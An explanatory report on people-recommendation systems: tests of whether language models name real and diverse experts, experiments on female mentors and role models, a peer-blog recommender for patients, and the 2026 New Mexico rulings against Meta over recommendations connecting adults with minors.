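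A much smaller test drew more attention. In February 2020 the AI researcher Marc Faddoul opened a new TikTok account and followed various people. Faddoul (2020) reported that the people the app suggested next looked almost the same as the person just followed. In an example from Vox's *There's something strange about TikTok recommendations* (2020), following a young-looking blonde woman brought up more young-looking blonde women. Faddoul got similar results with another new account. TikTok replied that the app doesn't use race or profile pictures and relies on collaborative filtering, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

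Both explanations could be true, since collaborative filtering can pick up users' preferences about looks without analysing photos. The creators it leaves out lose the same exposure either way. But one person judged a handful of suggestions by eye, without estimating how often look-alikes would appear by chance, so the test can't establish how common the pattern was. It also can't identify the cause. That would require comparing accounts with the same followers and similar videos but different profile pictures.

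## What controlled tests of language models that name experts show

Outsiders can test chatbots more easily than they can test closed social networks. Researchers can ask a language model a question hundreds of times, changing only one word, and compare the answers.

### How such a test works

The researchers ask a model to name a set number of experts and look up each name in a publication database. They then compare the people they find with the field, using measures such as parity (how closely the list matches the field's proportions) and diversity (how evenly the list divides among categories).

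Suppose a model lists ten physicists and the database contains nine of them. The list's factuality, the share of names found in the database, is 90%. If one of the nine is a woman and women make up 20% of the field, gender parity is 0.91. The researchers calculate parity and diversity only from names they could verify, so the tenth name affects neither, and adding invented women to a list would not improve its parity score.

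The lookup wrongly counts a real physicist as a mistake if the database is missing their papers, and it wrongly accepts an invented name if the name happens to belong to someone in the database.

The researchers repeat each question because a model may answer it differently the next time. They measure consistency between two lists by dividing the number of names they share by the number of distinct names across the two. Two lists of ten with five names in common have a consistency of 5/15, or 0.33.

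### Six models and a month of questions

The best-known tests are three studies that share the title *Whose Name Comes Up?*. According to Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?*, they began in 2021, when Lisette Espín-Noboa, a co-author of all three, was looking for keynote speakers for a workshop. Google Scholar, which ranked people by citations, returned page after page of men, and Espín-Noboa wondered whether language models would do better.

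Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested six models whose weights anyone can download: four versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. They asked each model to name physicists three times a day for 31 days, from December 2024 to January 2025. They checked the answers against the records of the American Physical Society (APS), which cover 468,090 authors from 1893 to 2020.

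The models had five tasks. In four, they named physicists: the top five or top 100, experts in a large or a small subfield, people active in the 1950s or the 2000s, and early-career or senior researchers. In the fifth, they named "statistical twins" of a given person, meaning physicists with a similar academic profile. The given person was either a real physicist or a politician, television character or made-up name.

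Most models named real physicists more than 80% of the time when asked for top experts, experts in a subfield or people from a given period. They did much worse with early-career researchers. For the larger Llama 3 model, 92% of the names it listed as senior physicists matched real authors, compared with 10% of those it listed as early-career physicists. At most 10% of the names in any model's early-career list belonged to someone who had first published within the past decade. Part of this failure comes from the database, which omits anyone who began publishing after 2020, so those names count as errors.

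The models were also poor at supporting their choices. In the subfield task, they had to name a paper by each expert. The best score for giving a real author, a real paper and the right subfield together was 28%, in condensed matter physics, which has about 86,000 authors. In physics education research, which has about 1,000 authors, no model scored above 1%. Gemma 2 gave the same non-existent paper for every expert in that subfield.

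On average, the proportion of women among the people recommended was close to their proportion among APS authors. But when the researchers asked for the top five physicists, four of the six models named only men. All the models under-represented people with Asian names, the largest group in the database, and over-represented people with White names. The results for Latino and Black names are unclear because the main text describes slight over-representation by most models, while an appendix describes under-representation in most tasks. Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the APS population but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

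The models also favoured prominent people. The average person on a top-five list ranked above 91% of APS authors by citations, and nearly half of Gemma 2's recommendations were Nobel laureates. A user who asks for the most influential physicists presumably wants famous ones, so these results don't necessarily show popularity bias. The subfield lists are better evidence because subject matters more there. The average person on them still ranked above 82% of APS authors in condensed matter and 74% in physics education.

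The twins task suggests that models sometimes match names instead of careers. The researchers asked for twins of a randomly chosen physicist who had a Spanish name, and the Llama models returned people with Latino names. Several models also returned physicists as twins of Kamala Harris, the former US vice-president. Only Gemma 2 responded with a request for a clearer definition of "twin" instead of an answer.

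### Twenty-two models

Espín-Noboa and Méndez repeated the physics tasks with 22 models, most of them newer, including versions of DeepSeek, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4, Mistral and Qwen3. They queried most models twice a day for 31 days ending in January 2026, and the two Gemini models over ten days in October 2025.

They used nine measures. Five concern technical quality: how often a model refuses, whether it returns a usable list, how often it repeats a name, how consistent it is and how many of the names are real. The other four concern the people named: whether they are linked by co-authorship, how similar their careers are, and the list's diversity and parity.

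Between 63% and 93% of the names were real, depending on the model, with DeepSeek scoring highest. The models did worse when asked for early-career researchers. On average, 73% of the names in those lists were real, compared with 90% in lists of senior physicists. The score for matching the requested career stage was 15% for early-career researchers and 80% for senior ones.

Parity for gender ranged from 0.54 to 0.70 across the models, but parity for citations ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. A citation parity of 0.40 means that 60% of the people on the list would have to be replaced with people from other citation levels for the list to match the field. A model can therefore come fairly close to the field's gender balance while mostly leaving out people with ordinary citation counts.

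Larger models more often produced a usable list and repeated fewer names, but small models did about as well at naming real people and had higher gender parity. Models with a reasoning mode, which work through intermediate steps before answering, named more real people but refused more often. Espín-Noboa and Méndez caution that these groups of models also differ in their training data and safety rules, so the comparison can't show that size or reasoning caused the differences.

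### Three attempted remedies

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also tested three changes that a user or developer can make without retraining a model: raising its temperature, asking for a particular mix of people, and turning on web search.

| Change | Real names | Usable lists | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Fewer for most models | Fewer for most models | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
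| Asking for a gender-balanced list | Fewer | Somewhat fewer | Rose for gender | Hardly changed for gender |
| Web search (Gemini 2.5 only) | About the same or slightly more | Fewer in most tasks | Fell for gender and ethnicity | Mostly stable, with small declines |

Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. If p is a word's probability at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

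p^(1/T)

In a simplified example where each name is a single word, a model might give one famous physicist a probability of 60%, another 30% and an invented name 10%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 47%, 33% and 19%. The second physicist gains a little, but the invented name's chance nearly doubles. A real but obscure physicist benefits only if the model already gives that person's name some probability.

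This fits what the researchers found when they varied the temperature from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures made the names vary more between answers but did not widen the range of people named. The Gemini models were an exception in that their accuracy improved slightly.

Asking for a balanced list was the only change that clearly increased diversity, but it also produced more refusals and fewer real names. Accuracy fell most when the researchers asked only for women, only for Black scientists or only for people with few citations, while asking only for men had little effect. A general request for a "diverse" list increased gender diversity but did not reliably increase diversity of ethnicity or prominence. Some models refused requests to select people by "perceived Black names" or "perceived White names" as discriminatory.

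With web search, Gemini produced fewer usable lists in most tasks, and its answers usually became less consistent. The main benefit was a small increase in real names. These results are less favourable than the abstract's claim that search improved technical quality. The drop in usable lists may matter little to a student, because the researchers required a strict machine-readable format and a person could still read many of the answers that failed to meet it.

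Combining search with a request for balance raised diversity and parity less than the request alone did, and the lists had more errors.

### Why a gain on one measure costs another

One reason is that a model seems to know too few people in the smaller group. In a hypothetical field where 15% of scholars are women, suppose a model can reliably name 60 men and eight women. A user asks it for 20 experts:

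| Request | Names given | Real names | Women among real names | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 17 men, 3 women | 100% | 15% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers | 10 men, 10 women | 90% | 44% | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The second list includes two made-up women because the model can't produce enough real names. The field has plenty of women to recommend, but the model's coverage of scholars is uneven, so accuracy falls. With a complete directory of scholars, the model could balance the list without made-up names.

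Parity falls because an equal split doesn't match the field, and better knowledge would not remove that conflict. In the actual tests, though, gender parity hardly changed on average. This can happen if a list starts with too few women for the field and ends with too many.

Some of the loss of accuracy may also be an artefact of gaps in the database. If it lacks women or Black physicists who publish outside APS journals or who started recently, the tests count them as invented. The tests can't show how much of the drop this explains.

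Web search finds people who are prominent online, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez point out that these are more often senior scholars or people in richer countries. That could explain why search helped Gemini name real people but from a narrower range. The researchers suggest connecting models to databases of scholars instead of the open web, but did not test this.

### A doctoral student looking for an adviser

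The third study comes closest to mentor matching. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues told models to answer as a doctoral student seeking an adviser or as a director seeking people to hire. They also varied the language (English, German or Spanish), the country where the student or director was, the field, the seniority of the professor and the number of names requested (one, five or ten). This made 2,160 questions. They sent each question ten times to each of 43 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, for a total of 928,800 queries. They checked the answers against records of 6.7 million scholars in six disciplines.

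It made almost no difference whether a student or a recruiter asked the question, or in which language. The models therefore barely distinguished a student's needs from an employer's, even though a good adviser is not always a good hire.

Asking for ten names instead of one had a much larger effect, lowering the share of verified scholars who worked in the right field by about 42 percentage points. A student who asks for a long list to get beyond the famous names may therefore get many people from the wrong field.

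Longer lists also had higher parity, but mostly for mathematical reasons, so the rise doesn't mean that the model chose more fairly. In a field that is 30% women, a list of one man has a gender parity of 0.70 and a list of one woman has 0.30. Only a longer list can reach 1.

The experts named also depended on the country in the question. A student or recruiter in Japan was given people from a narrower range of countries and ethnic groups, with more publications and citations, than one in Germany. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that part of this difference could come from errors in the records, because databases sometimes combine the publications of several people whose Asian names look the same in the Latin alphabet.

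A student in Japan was also about 18 percentage points more likely than one in Germany to get local names, and a student in Ecuador was about 30 points less likely. In the study, a scholar in another country counts as a location error, even though the prompt included the student's location but no request for someone nearby. A student in Ecuador might welcome an adviser abroad, so this result is better evidence of unequal local coverage than of wrong answers.

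The models were again worse at naming junior people. The people they named matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points more often when the request was for senior professors than when it was for junior ones. This gap probably overstates the problem, because the study counted people as junior only if they had first published within the past ten years. Someone who published a first paper as a student in 2013 and became a professor in 2022 would count as a mistake if a model named them as a junior professor.

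The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in whether an answer was usable, but for only 2% to 7% of the variation that the researchers could explain in the four main measures of diversity and parity. Switching to a better model therefore reduced errors but did little to change who appeared. When the researchers added up parity for gender, ethnicity, publications and citations, the models that did well on both accuracy and parity reached only 2.2 to 2.4 out of 4.

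That low total should be read with the same caution as the physics results on fame. The researchers asked for professors but compared the people named with everyone in the records, including people who had published little. Professors would have more publications than this group even if a model picked them at random. A comparison with other professors in the same field would separate the effect of the request from the model's bias.

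### Why other studies disagree

*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) reports more reassuring results. Its researchers asked three models, including ChatGPT-4 and GLM, to recommend papers, and found no significant difference between the papers' authors and the real distribution of gender, race or country. They also rejected the hypothesis that the models favoured highly cited papers.

Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised scientists, using a dataset of 100,000 physicists. Recognition was clearly unequal and rose strongly with citations.

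| Study | What the models did | Women | Ethnicity or region |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Recommended?* | Recommended papers | Almost the same share as in reality | Slightly fewer White authors from two models; no significant difference |
| Barolo and colleagues | Named physicists | Close to their share on average, but absent from many top-five lists | Too few Asian names, too many White names |
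| Liu and colleagues | Recognised physicists | Under-recognised | Africa, Asia and Latin America under-recognised |

The first two studies had largely similar results on gender. In both, the average list reproduced the field's male majority, which counts as bias if the baseline is an equal split but not if it is the field's actual makeup. Women disappeared from the lists when the request was for the top five experts, which can't be seen from the average.

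Even when everyone accepts the field as the baseline, the choice of reference group within it can reverse the conclusion about whether a list includes too few women. If women are 20% of all authors in a field but 10% of its senior professors, a list with 14% women has too few compared with all authors and too many compared with senior professors.

The tasks also differ. A recommended paper lists all its authors, including junior colleagues whom a model might never name if asked for an expert. This could make a list of papers more representative than a list of people. The difference between recommending papers and naming people could also explain part of the disagreement over citations, since a famous scientist may have written some little-cited papers. Recognition tests differ from both because the researchers supply the name. A model may fail to recognise thousands of women and still produce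 a short list with the right share of women, as long as it can name a few others.

A finding of no significant difference is also weaker than a finding of no difference. *Who Gets Recommended?* used the chi-square test, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If women are 20% of a field and 15 of 100 recommended authors, χ² is 1.6, below the usual significance threshold of 3.8. If women are 150 of 1,000 recommended authors, χ² is 15.6, far above the threshold. The gap is five percentage points in both cases, but only the larger sample shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

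Differences between models may explain the rest. The models in *Who Gets Recommended?* were already in use by 2024, since *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) reports the same results in nearly the same words. The study suggests that developers had trained its models to reduce bias, which might account for the slightly higher shares of Asian and Latino authors. Barolo and colleagues tested different models, most of them smaller. Nobody has separated the effects of model, task and baseline by giving the same models both tasks and comparing the answers with the same population.

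Experiments that change only a person's identity avoid the dispute over baselines. If a model judges the same work differently when only the author's institution changes, researchers don't need to know what share of the field works there. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a peer-review experiment in which a model assessed work under fictitious authors' names. The researchers varied the names' apparent gender and ethnicity and the prestige of the author's institution across ten fields, and included versions without a name. From 402,500 responses, they concluded that the model favored prestige over merit. This design can't test which experts a model names from memory, because the scholars are fictitious, but it would suit a mentoring site that gives a model a fixed set of profiles to rank.

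### Newer models

The newest models in the three *Whose Name Comes Up?* studies date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. The figures for invented names are the most likely to be out of date, because accuracy varied widely between models. The pattern of who gets named may last longer, because it varied little between models in the largest study. Espín-Noboa and Méndez have published their code and data, so other researchers can test these predictions by putting the same questions to new models. In July 2026, Li and Shi introduced NameRank, a measure of how well models recognise people.

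## What experiments and surveys say about similar peers and role models

If a woman would do better with a female mentor than with a male one, a recommender that matches similar people may help her, even though homophily can also divide a network. Counting the women on a list of experts doesn't show whether a woman who uses the list would benefit in this way. The randomised experiments on this question mostly concern women in male-dominated fields.

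### Female and male mentors in engineering

The best evidence comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where women made up 16% of engineering students. Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017), in *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences*, randomly assigned 150 new female students to a female mentor (52 women), a male mentor (51) or no mentor (47). The mentors were older engineering students who met their mentees about once a month for a year. Neither the mentors nor the mentees knew that the study was about the mentor's gender.

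In *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts*, Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta (2022) followed the same women until a year after graduation. STEM in the table stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Outcome | Female mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in engineering after one year | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| Engineering internship during college | 82% | 65% | 61% |
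| Engineering degree | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Degree in any STEM subject | 92% | 78% | 81% |

Women with female mentors also kept their sense of belonging in engineering during the first year, while it fell in the other two groups. First-year grades had no clear relation to who left.

The first-year percentages are based on small numbers. Nine women with male mentors left engineering, compared with five without mentors, and a difference that size could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that male mentors caused women to leave, but it provides little evidence that they helped women stay.

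The later results are weaker, and the differences in engineering degrees could be due to chance. Women with female mentors were more likely to earn STEM degrees than women in the other two groups combined, partly because some had moved to subjects such as computer science or biology. But the 11-percentage-point gap between them and the women without mentors was not statistically significant on its own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a sample this small could miss real differences.

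The study's design is strong. In 2021, the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service, found that the original paper met its standards without reservations because the study was randomised and few participants dropped out.

The women met male and female mentors equally often and rated them as equally supportive, but felt somewhat closer to the female mentors. A mentoring site that recorded only meetings and ratings would have found almost no difference between the two groups of mentors.

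### Role models who visit once

A role model can influence people without a lasting relationship. Porter and Serra, in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, describe an experiment at Southern Methodist University in Texas. In spring 2016 they randomly chose four of ten introductory economics classes for visits by two female graduates, who each spent 15 minutes talking about their careers. The visits raised women's chance of majoring in economics by 8 percentage points, from a baseline of 9%, and had no detectable effect on men.

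About 130 women were in the visited classes, so the result amounts to roughly ten extra economics majors. With so few classes, randomisation couldn't make the two groups alike. Women made up 38% of students in the visited classes and 51% in the others. Porter and Serra used the previous year's classes to adjust for lasting differences, but this can't remove every difference between the students who enrolled in 2016.

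In *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 19,451 students in 601 classes at 98 high schools around Paris. Fifty-six women with scientific careers gave one-hour talks in about half of the classes. Among girls in the final year of the science track, the talks raised the share who went on to selective STEM programmes by 3.1 percentage points, from 11%, and the share who entered male-dominated STEM programmes by 3.4 points, from 17%. The talks had no detectable effect on the subjects that girls two years younger chose.

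Both experiments compared a visit by a woman to no visit. Neither included male role models, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the speaker's gender.

The French results also suggest that gender alone is a poor basis for choosing a role model. Thirty-five of the speakers worked for the cosmetics company L'Oréal, whose foundation ran the programme, and 21 were young researchers. The L'Oréal employees raised girls' enrolment in selective STEM programmes by 5.4 points, while the researchers had no detectable effect, even though they were closer to the students in age (30 on average, compared with 36). This comparison is weaker than the main one because the speakers chose which schools to visit, but the two groups spoke to similar students.

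Breda and colleagues found that the most effective speakers made scientific careers attractive without dwelling on the shortage of women. Among younger girls, the talks unintentionally raised the share who thought that women don't really like science from 16% to 21%, and the share who thought that women face discrimination in scientific jobs from 60% to 73%. The belief about discrimination may be realistic, but neither belief is likely to attract girls to science.

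Porter and Serra chose their speakers carefully. Two female economics students shortlisted ten men and eight women from the university's graduates, interviewed those who were available, and picked the two they found most impressive. A recommender that showed women to other women based on gender alone would omit this selection.

### Peers for patients and carers

Patients often want to hear from someone with the same illness. CaringBridge is a website where patients and their families write blogs about an illness, mostly for people they already know. *Some other poor soul's problems* (Levonian, Zent and colleagues, 2022) surveyed CaringBridge users about what would make them want to read another author's blog. Of those who answered, 84% chose a similar diagnosis or similar symptoms, 54% a similar treatment and 51% good writing. Only 14% chose a similar cultural background, though the researchers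 suspect this wording was too vague to reveal preferences about age, gender or ethnicity.

The researchers then built a recommender and sent 79 authors weekly emails, each suggesting five blogs. Over 11 emails, participants clicked on 5.3% of the suggestions. Forty-nine of the 79 never clicked on any, and nine left a comment or reaction. One mutual relationship formed, involving a user who had made a quarter of all the clicks.

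Levonian and colleagues ran a feasibility study without a randomised control group, so it can't show whether the suggestions made anyone feel better supported. They found no clear harm to participants or to the bloggers whose blogs participants visited. But they measured the bloggers' activity on the site and didn't ask them how it felt to hear from strangers. One participant left the only comment on a post announcing a death.

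The study also compared recommendation methods on past data. The researchers used a model trained on earlier contacts between authors. It placed the blog that a user had actually contacted among its top five suggestions 19% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a method based on similarity. However, in a test with 5,000 suggestions, the similarity method recommended 3,403 different blogs, while the trained model recommended 735.

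The similarity method's low accuracy doesn't prove that similar strangers make poor matches. Most past contacts on CaringBridge were probably between people who already knew each other, and the method wasn't designed to find acquaintances. It also used a general measure of similarity, which may have missed the shared diagnosis that users wanted.

### When comparison discourages people

A shared diagnosis can make another patient's bad news more frightening. One CaringBridge participant stopped the emails because it was hard to read about other people's cancer while going through treatment. Levonian and colleagues also cite research showing that contacts who were doing well could increase stress. The danger is greater with some conditions, such as when a system leads someone with an eating disorder to accounts that promote eating disorders.

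Psychologists use the term "upward comparison" for comparing oneself with someone more successful. In a 1997 experiment, Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda had accounting students read about an outstanding student who was about to graduate. First-year students who read about her rated themselves more highly than those who hadn't. Final-year students, who had little time left to match her record, showed no such increase. Upward comparison can also discourage people. In 2016, Todd Rogers and Avi Feller found that students in an online course who happened to grade excellent essays by their classmates were more likely to quit.

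These studies suggest that a successful person is most likely to discourage people who feel they should already be as good, or who no longer have time to catch up. The French experiment partly fits this pattern, since its effects on enrolment were concentrated among girls who were good at mathematics. But selective programmes admit students on their grades, so weaker students may have been inspired but unable to get in.

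Popularity bias could make discouragement more likely by ranking the most famous people first. A beginner who asks a chatbot for a role model in physics and gets a list of Nobel laureates may learn little about what to do next year. The example of someone only a few years ahead, like the mentors in Massachusetts, may be easier to follow. This isn't a firm rule, because one of the speakers in Texas had graduated 25 years earlier and was a senior director at an international company.

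### Narrower networks and less influence

People similar to a student can understand the student's difficulties but may know fewer people who can help. Dennehy and Dasgupta mention research suggesting that women benefit more from male mentors in some professional settings, because men there have more resources and can lend their mentees legitimacy. The experiment in Massachusetts can't settle this because its mentors were students, who had little power to hire or promote anyone, and its participants were at the start of college. Dennehy and Dasgupta expect the mentor's gender to matter less later on, and they see male faculty as important career sponsors.

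A mixture of similar and different people may work best. Wu and colleagues describe research by Yang and colleagues on women in American business schools, who got higher-ranking jobs if they had a close circle of female colleagues as well as men in their wider networks. That study observed existing networks, so women with better prospects may have built different ones. But its findings fit the LinkedIn experiments, in which distant contacts did more than close ones to help people change jobs. A student might need one person who has faced the same obstacles and several others who know about vacancies. A recommender that suggests only similar people would provide the first but not the others.

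The case for matching by ethnicity is less certain than for matching by gender. Two-thirds of the women in the Massachusetts experiment were white and fewer than 3% were black. Both papers leave the effect of shared ethnicity to future research.

### Thirty students and three mentors

Even if similar mentors help, there may be too few of them. Suppose a university has 100 students, 30 of them from a minority, and 50 mentors, three of them from that minority. Each student asks one mentor for help, each mentor can take two students, and requests spread evenly among the eligible mentors.

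| Matching rule | Requests per minority mentor | Requests per majority mentor | Minority students who get a mentor | Minority students who get a minority mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore background | 2 | 2 | 30 | About 2 |
| Match only people with the same background | 10 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Fill the minority mentors' places, then use any free mentor | 2 | 2 | 30 | 6 |

Under strict matching, 24 minority students have no mentor while 24 places with majority mentors stay empty. Minority mentors get ten requests each, nearly seven times as many as their majority colleagues, and those who feel unable to refuse would have ten students each. If reading and answering each request takes half an hour, minority mentors spend five hours on requests and majority mentors spend about 45 minutes.

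The third rule avoids both problems, but someone must still decide which six students get the minority mentors. Giving priority to students who say a shared background matters to them would probably do more good than assuming all 30 want the same thing.

Too many requests could also lower a mentor's ranking. A minority mentor who receives ten requests and accepts two has an acceptance rate of 20%, while majority mentors can accept everyone who asks. A mentoring site that ranked mentors partly by their past acceptances, as Facebook's friend recommender does, would treat an overloaded mentor as an unwilling one and show that mentor to fewer students. This would reduce the mentor's workload but also hide them from students who might benefit most.

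*Ethical and Social Considerations in Automatic Expert Identification and People Recommendation* (Larsen-Ledet, Mitra and Lindley, 2022) raises a similar concern about workplace software that identifies experts from their documents. Being named as an expert can bring opportunities, but also extra work that leaves less time to develop new expertise. The paper is an argument without data, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether minority staff do more of the extra work.

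The shortage depends on who can be a mentor. If the university recruited 50 older students and 30% belonged to the minority, it would have 15 minority mentors, and strict matching would send each one two requests. Dennehy and Dasgupta chose students as mentors partly to avoid burdening the few women on the faculty. But older students usually have less influence than professors.

### From assigned mentors to suggested ones

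The mentors in Massachusetts had much more support than mentors in a typical online match. Faculty recommended them, the researchers trained them and paid them $100 for each mentee, and each mentee had an assigned mentor. On a mentoring platform, a student has to notice a suggestion, write to the mentor and get a reply, and people drop out at each step.

In Massachusetts, women with female mentors were 11 percentage points more likely to earn a STEM degree than women without mentors. If 5% of the women who see a platform's suggestions end up with a female mentor, and each becomes that much more likely to earn a STEM degree, the share of STEM graduates among all the women who saw the suggestions would rise by only about half a percentage point. The women who act on the suggestions might also be the most confident ones, who need a mentor least.

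One-off encounters with role models may be easier to automate, because nobody has to accept a request. But the speakers in Texas and France came to the classroom in person, while an app's users can scroll past a profile. For *People you may ignore*, Cardozo (2019) interviewed eight people who had used social networks for about ten years, and most said they ignored suggestions of people to connect with. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the low click rate on CaringBridge is consistent with their answers.

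A mentoring site could test the effect directly by randomly deciding which women see female mentors first. It would need to follow everyone who saw the suggestions, including those who never wrote to a mentor, and record whether they stayed in their field.

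## What court records and investigations show about dangerous matches

In the Massachusetts experiment, faculty recommended the mentors, and researchers trained them. Social networks suggest strangers to one another without that kind of vetting, and some of those strangers are dangerous. The most detailed record of this comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico brought in December 2023 against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

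In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, 2026). After hearing more evidence without a jury, a judge ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram had helped create a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that belong to everyone (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). Much of the ruling concerns mental health and compulsive use, but it also examines how the platforms' recommendations connected adults with children.

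### Evidence from inside Meta

In June 2019 Meta studied inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram. Its internal document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A groomer is an adult who wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually.

Meta made this measurement itself, more than four years before the lawsuit, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the problem. But the judgment doesn't explain how Meta identified groomers, or give the share of teenagers among the people recommended to other adults. If that share was also 26%, Instagram was failing to protect teenagers but wasn't recommending them to groomers at a higher rate than to other adults.

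The same document contains evidence that Instagram's recommendations steered users toward minors. In internal tests, users who followed minors' accounts were recommended similar accounts and saw photos of teenagers in Explore, Instagram's page of suggested posts. A recommender that learns from past follows would normally behave this way.

In an internal chat in October 2020, a Meta employee wrote that "People You May Know", Facebook's friend recommender, "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". This is weaker evidence than a research report, because the judgment doesn't give the employee's source for the number or Meta's definition of a violating connection.

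The 80% figure also has to be compared with the recommender's share of all new friendships. If ten in every 1,000 new friendships are violating ones, and the recommender produces 600 of the 1,000 friendships and eight of the ten violations, a suggested friendship is about 2.7 times as likely to be a violation as any other. If it produces 800 of the 1,000 friendships and the same eight violations, suggested friendships are no riskier than the rest. The recommender produces most of the violating friendships in both cases, but it selects dangerous pairs at a higher rate than people do by themselves only in the first.

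Arturo Bejar, a former senior engineering director at Meta who worked on user safety there, testified to the jury that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that this includes connecting an adult who is interested in little girls with little girls. This is his informed opinion, and it fits the 2019 tests.

After hearing all the evidence, the judge found that the connections algorithms recommend between adults and adolescents create "the most significant harm" in sextortion, grooming and similar abuse. Sextortion means threatening to expose sexual images of someone, usually to get money. The judge's finding carries more weight than one employee's message because both sides could challenge the evidence behind it. But the judge decided only which cause matters most, and did not estimate how much abuse would remain if Meta stopped recommending people.

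### The contrast with WhatsApp

The judge relied partly on a comparison of Meta's Instagram and Facebook, which recommend people and posts, with its WhatsApp, which carries private messages and recommends neither. The court found that WhatsApp was not a contributing cause of the nuisance and left it out of the main orders.

New Mexico had also asked the court to prohibit end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages. The judge refused to prohibit it on Facebook and found that on WhatsApp the privacy benefits outweighed the risk to adolescents. Meta had already dropped this encryption on Instagram, and the court ordered the company not to restore it. The judge concluded that the risks of communication come mainly from the recommendations that introduce people, rather than from the private conversations that follow.

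The comparison supports that conclusion but can't prove it. People mostly use WhatsApp to talk to people whose phone numbers they already have, so WhatsApp would probably produce fewer contacts between strangers than Instagram even if Instagram recommended no one. Encryption may also hide some abuse on WhatsApp. A child psychiatrist who treats victims of sex trafficking told the court that social media, including WhatsApp, lets predators target children from anywhere.

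New Mexico's own representative testified that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, but the judgment doesn't cover how those criminals find their victims.

### Meta's defence

Meta argued that it was immune under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The judge answered that New Mexico was suing over the platforms' design, not users' posts. No binding precedent settled the question in New Mexico, so the judge relied on decisions from elsewhere, and an appeals court could disagree. In one of those decisions, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression.

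Meta also argued that many things affect teenagers' mental health, and that a shortage of police resources was a cause of sexual exploitation on its platforms. The judge accepted that other factors and companies contributed to these harms, but held that this didn't excuse Meta from dealing with its own share.

New Mexico's investigators gathered evidence using decoy accounts that posed as children, and Meta criticised their methods outside court. According to SFist's *Meta and Google Found Liable in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), a Meta spokesman accused the investigators of using photos of real children without consent, posting sexualised content and befriending large numbers of adult strangers. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the criticism a distraction.

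If the accusation is accurate, it limits what the decoys can show. A recommender responds to what an account does, so an account that adds many strangers will get different suggestions than an ordinary 13-year-old would. The accusation doesn't affect the 26% and 80% figures, which came from Meta.

Meta said after both the verdict and the August ruling that it would appeal. The orders apply only in New Mexico and set no deadline for Meta to introduce the new safeguards, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. They last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta pays a bond.

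### What the court ordered

The order most relevant to people recommenders bars Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to it. Adults can still search for a particular child by name or username, so that relatives and family friends can find each other.

Several other orders support the ban:

- Instagram accounts of under-18s must be private by default, and Meta may not recommend private accounts at all.
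- On Facebook, under-18s may by default have only other under-18s as friends.
- Adults may not send messages to under-18s they aren't connected to.
- Only a parent or guardian can approve a change to the default settings, unless the teenager is legally independent.

The court had found that Instagram and Facebook also recommend predators' accounts to children, but the order doesn't expressly forbid recommending adults to minors. A complete ban would block many harmless suggestions on Instagram, where teenagers follow athletes and musicians. The default limit on Facebook friends and the ban on messages from strangers provide some of the missing protection.

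All of this depends on Meta knowing which users are children, and the judge called age verification the key to making the platforms safe. But a federal privacy law restricts what companies may collect from children under 13, including the data Meta would need to train software to recognise them. The judge described the resulting age measures as "far from ideal or sufficient".

The jury's $375 million penalty is $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. To count violations, the jury had to estimate how many under-18s in New Mexico used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away had they known. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of misled users and doesn't show how many children were contacted by an adult.

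The judge added a fund of $567 million to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and $33 million for prevention, with the rest for referrals and administration. The judge cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the amount further because other companies share responsibility. The fund covers psychological harm from social media in general as well as sexual exploitation, so its size doesn't measure the damage done by recommended contacts.

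### What the court refused

New Mexico also wanted Meta to redesign its algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, an expert for the state, testified that Meta could give more weight to safety and wellbeing, ask users more often what they value, and measure the value of recommendations over longer periods. The judge cited this testimony but issued no orders on how the algorithms work.

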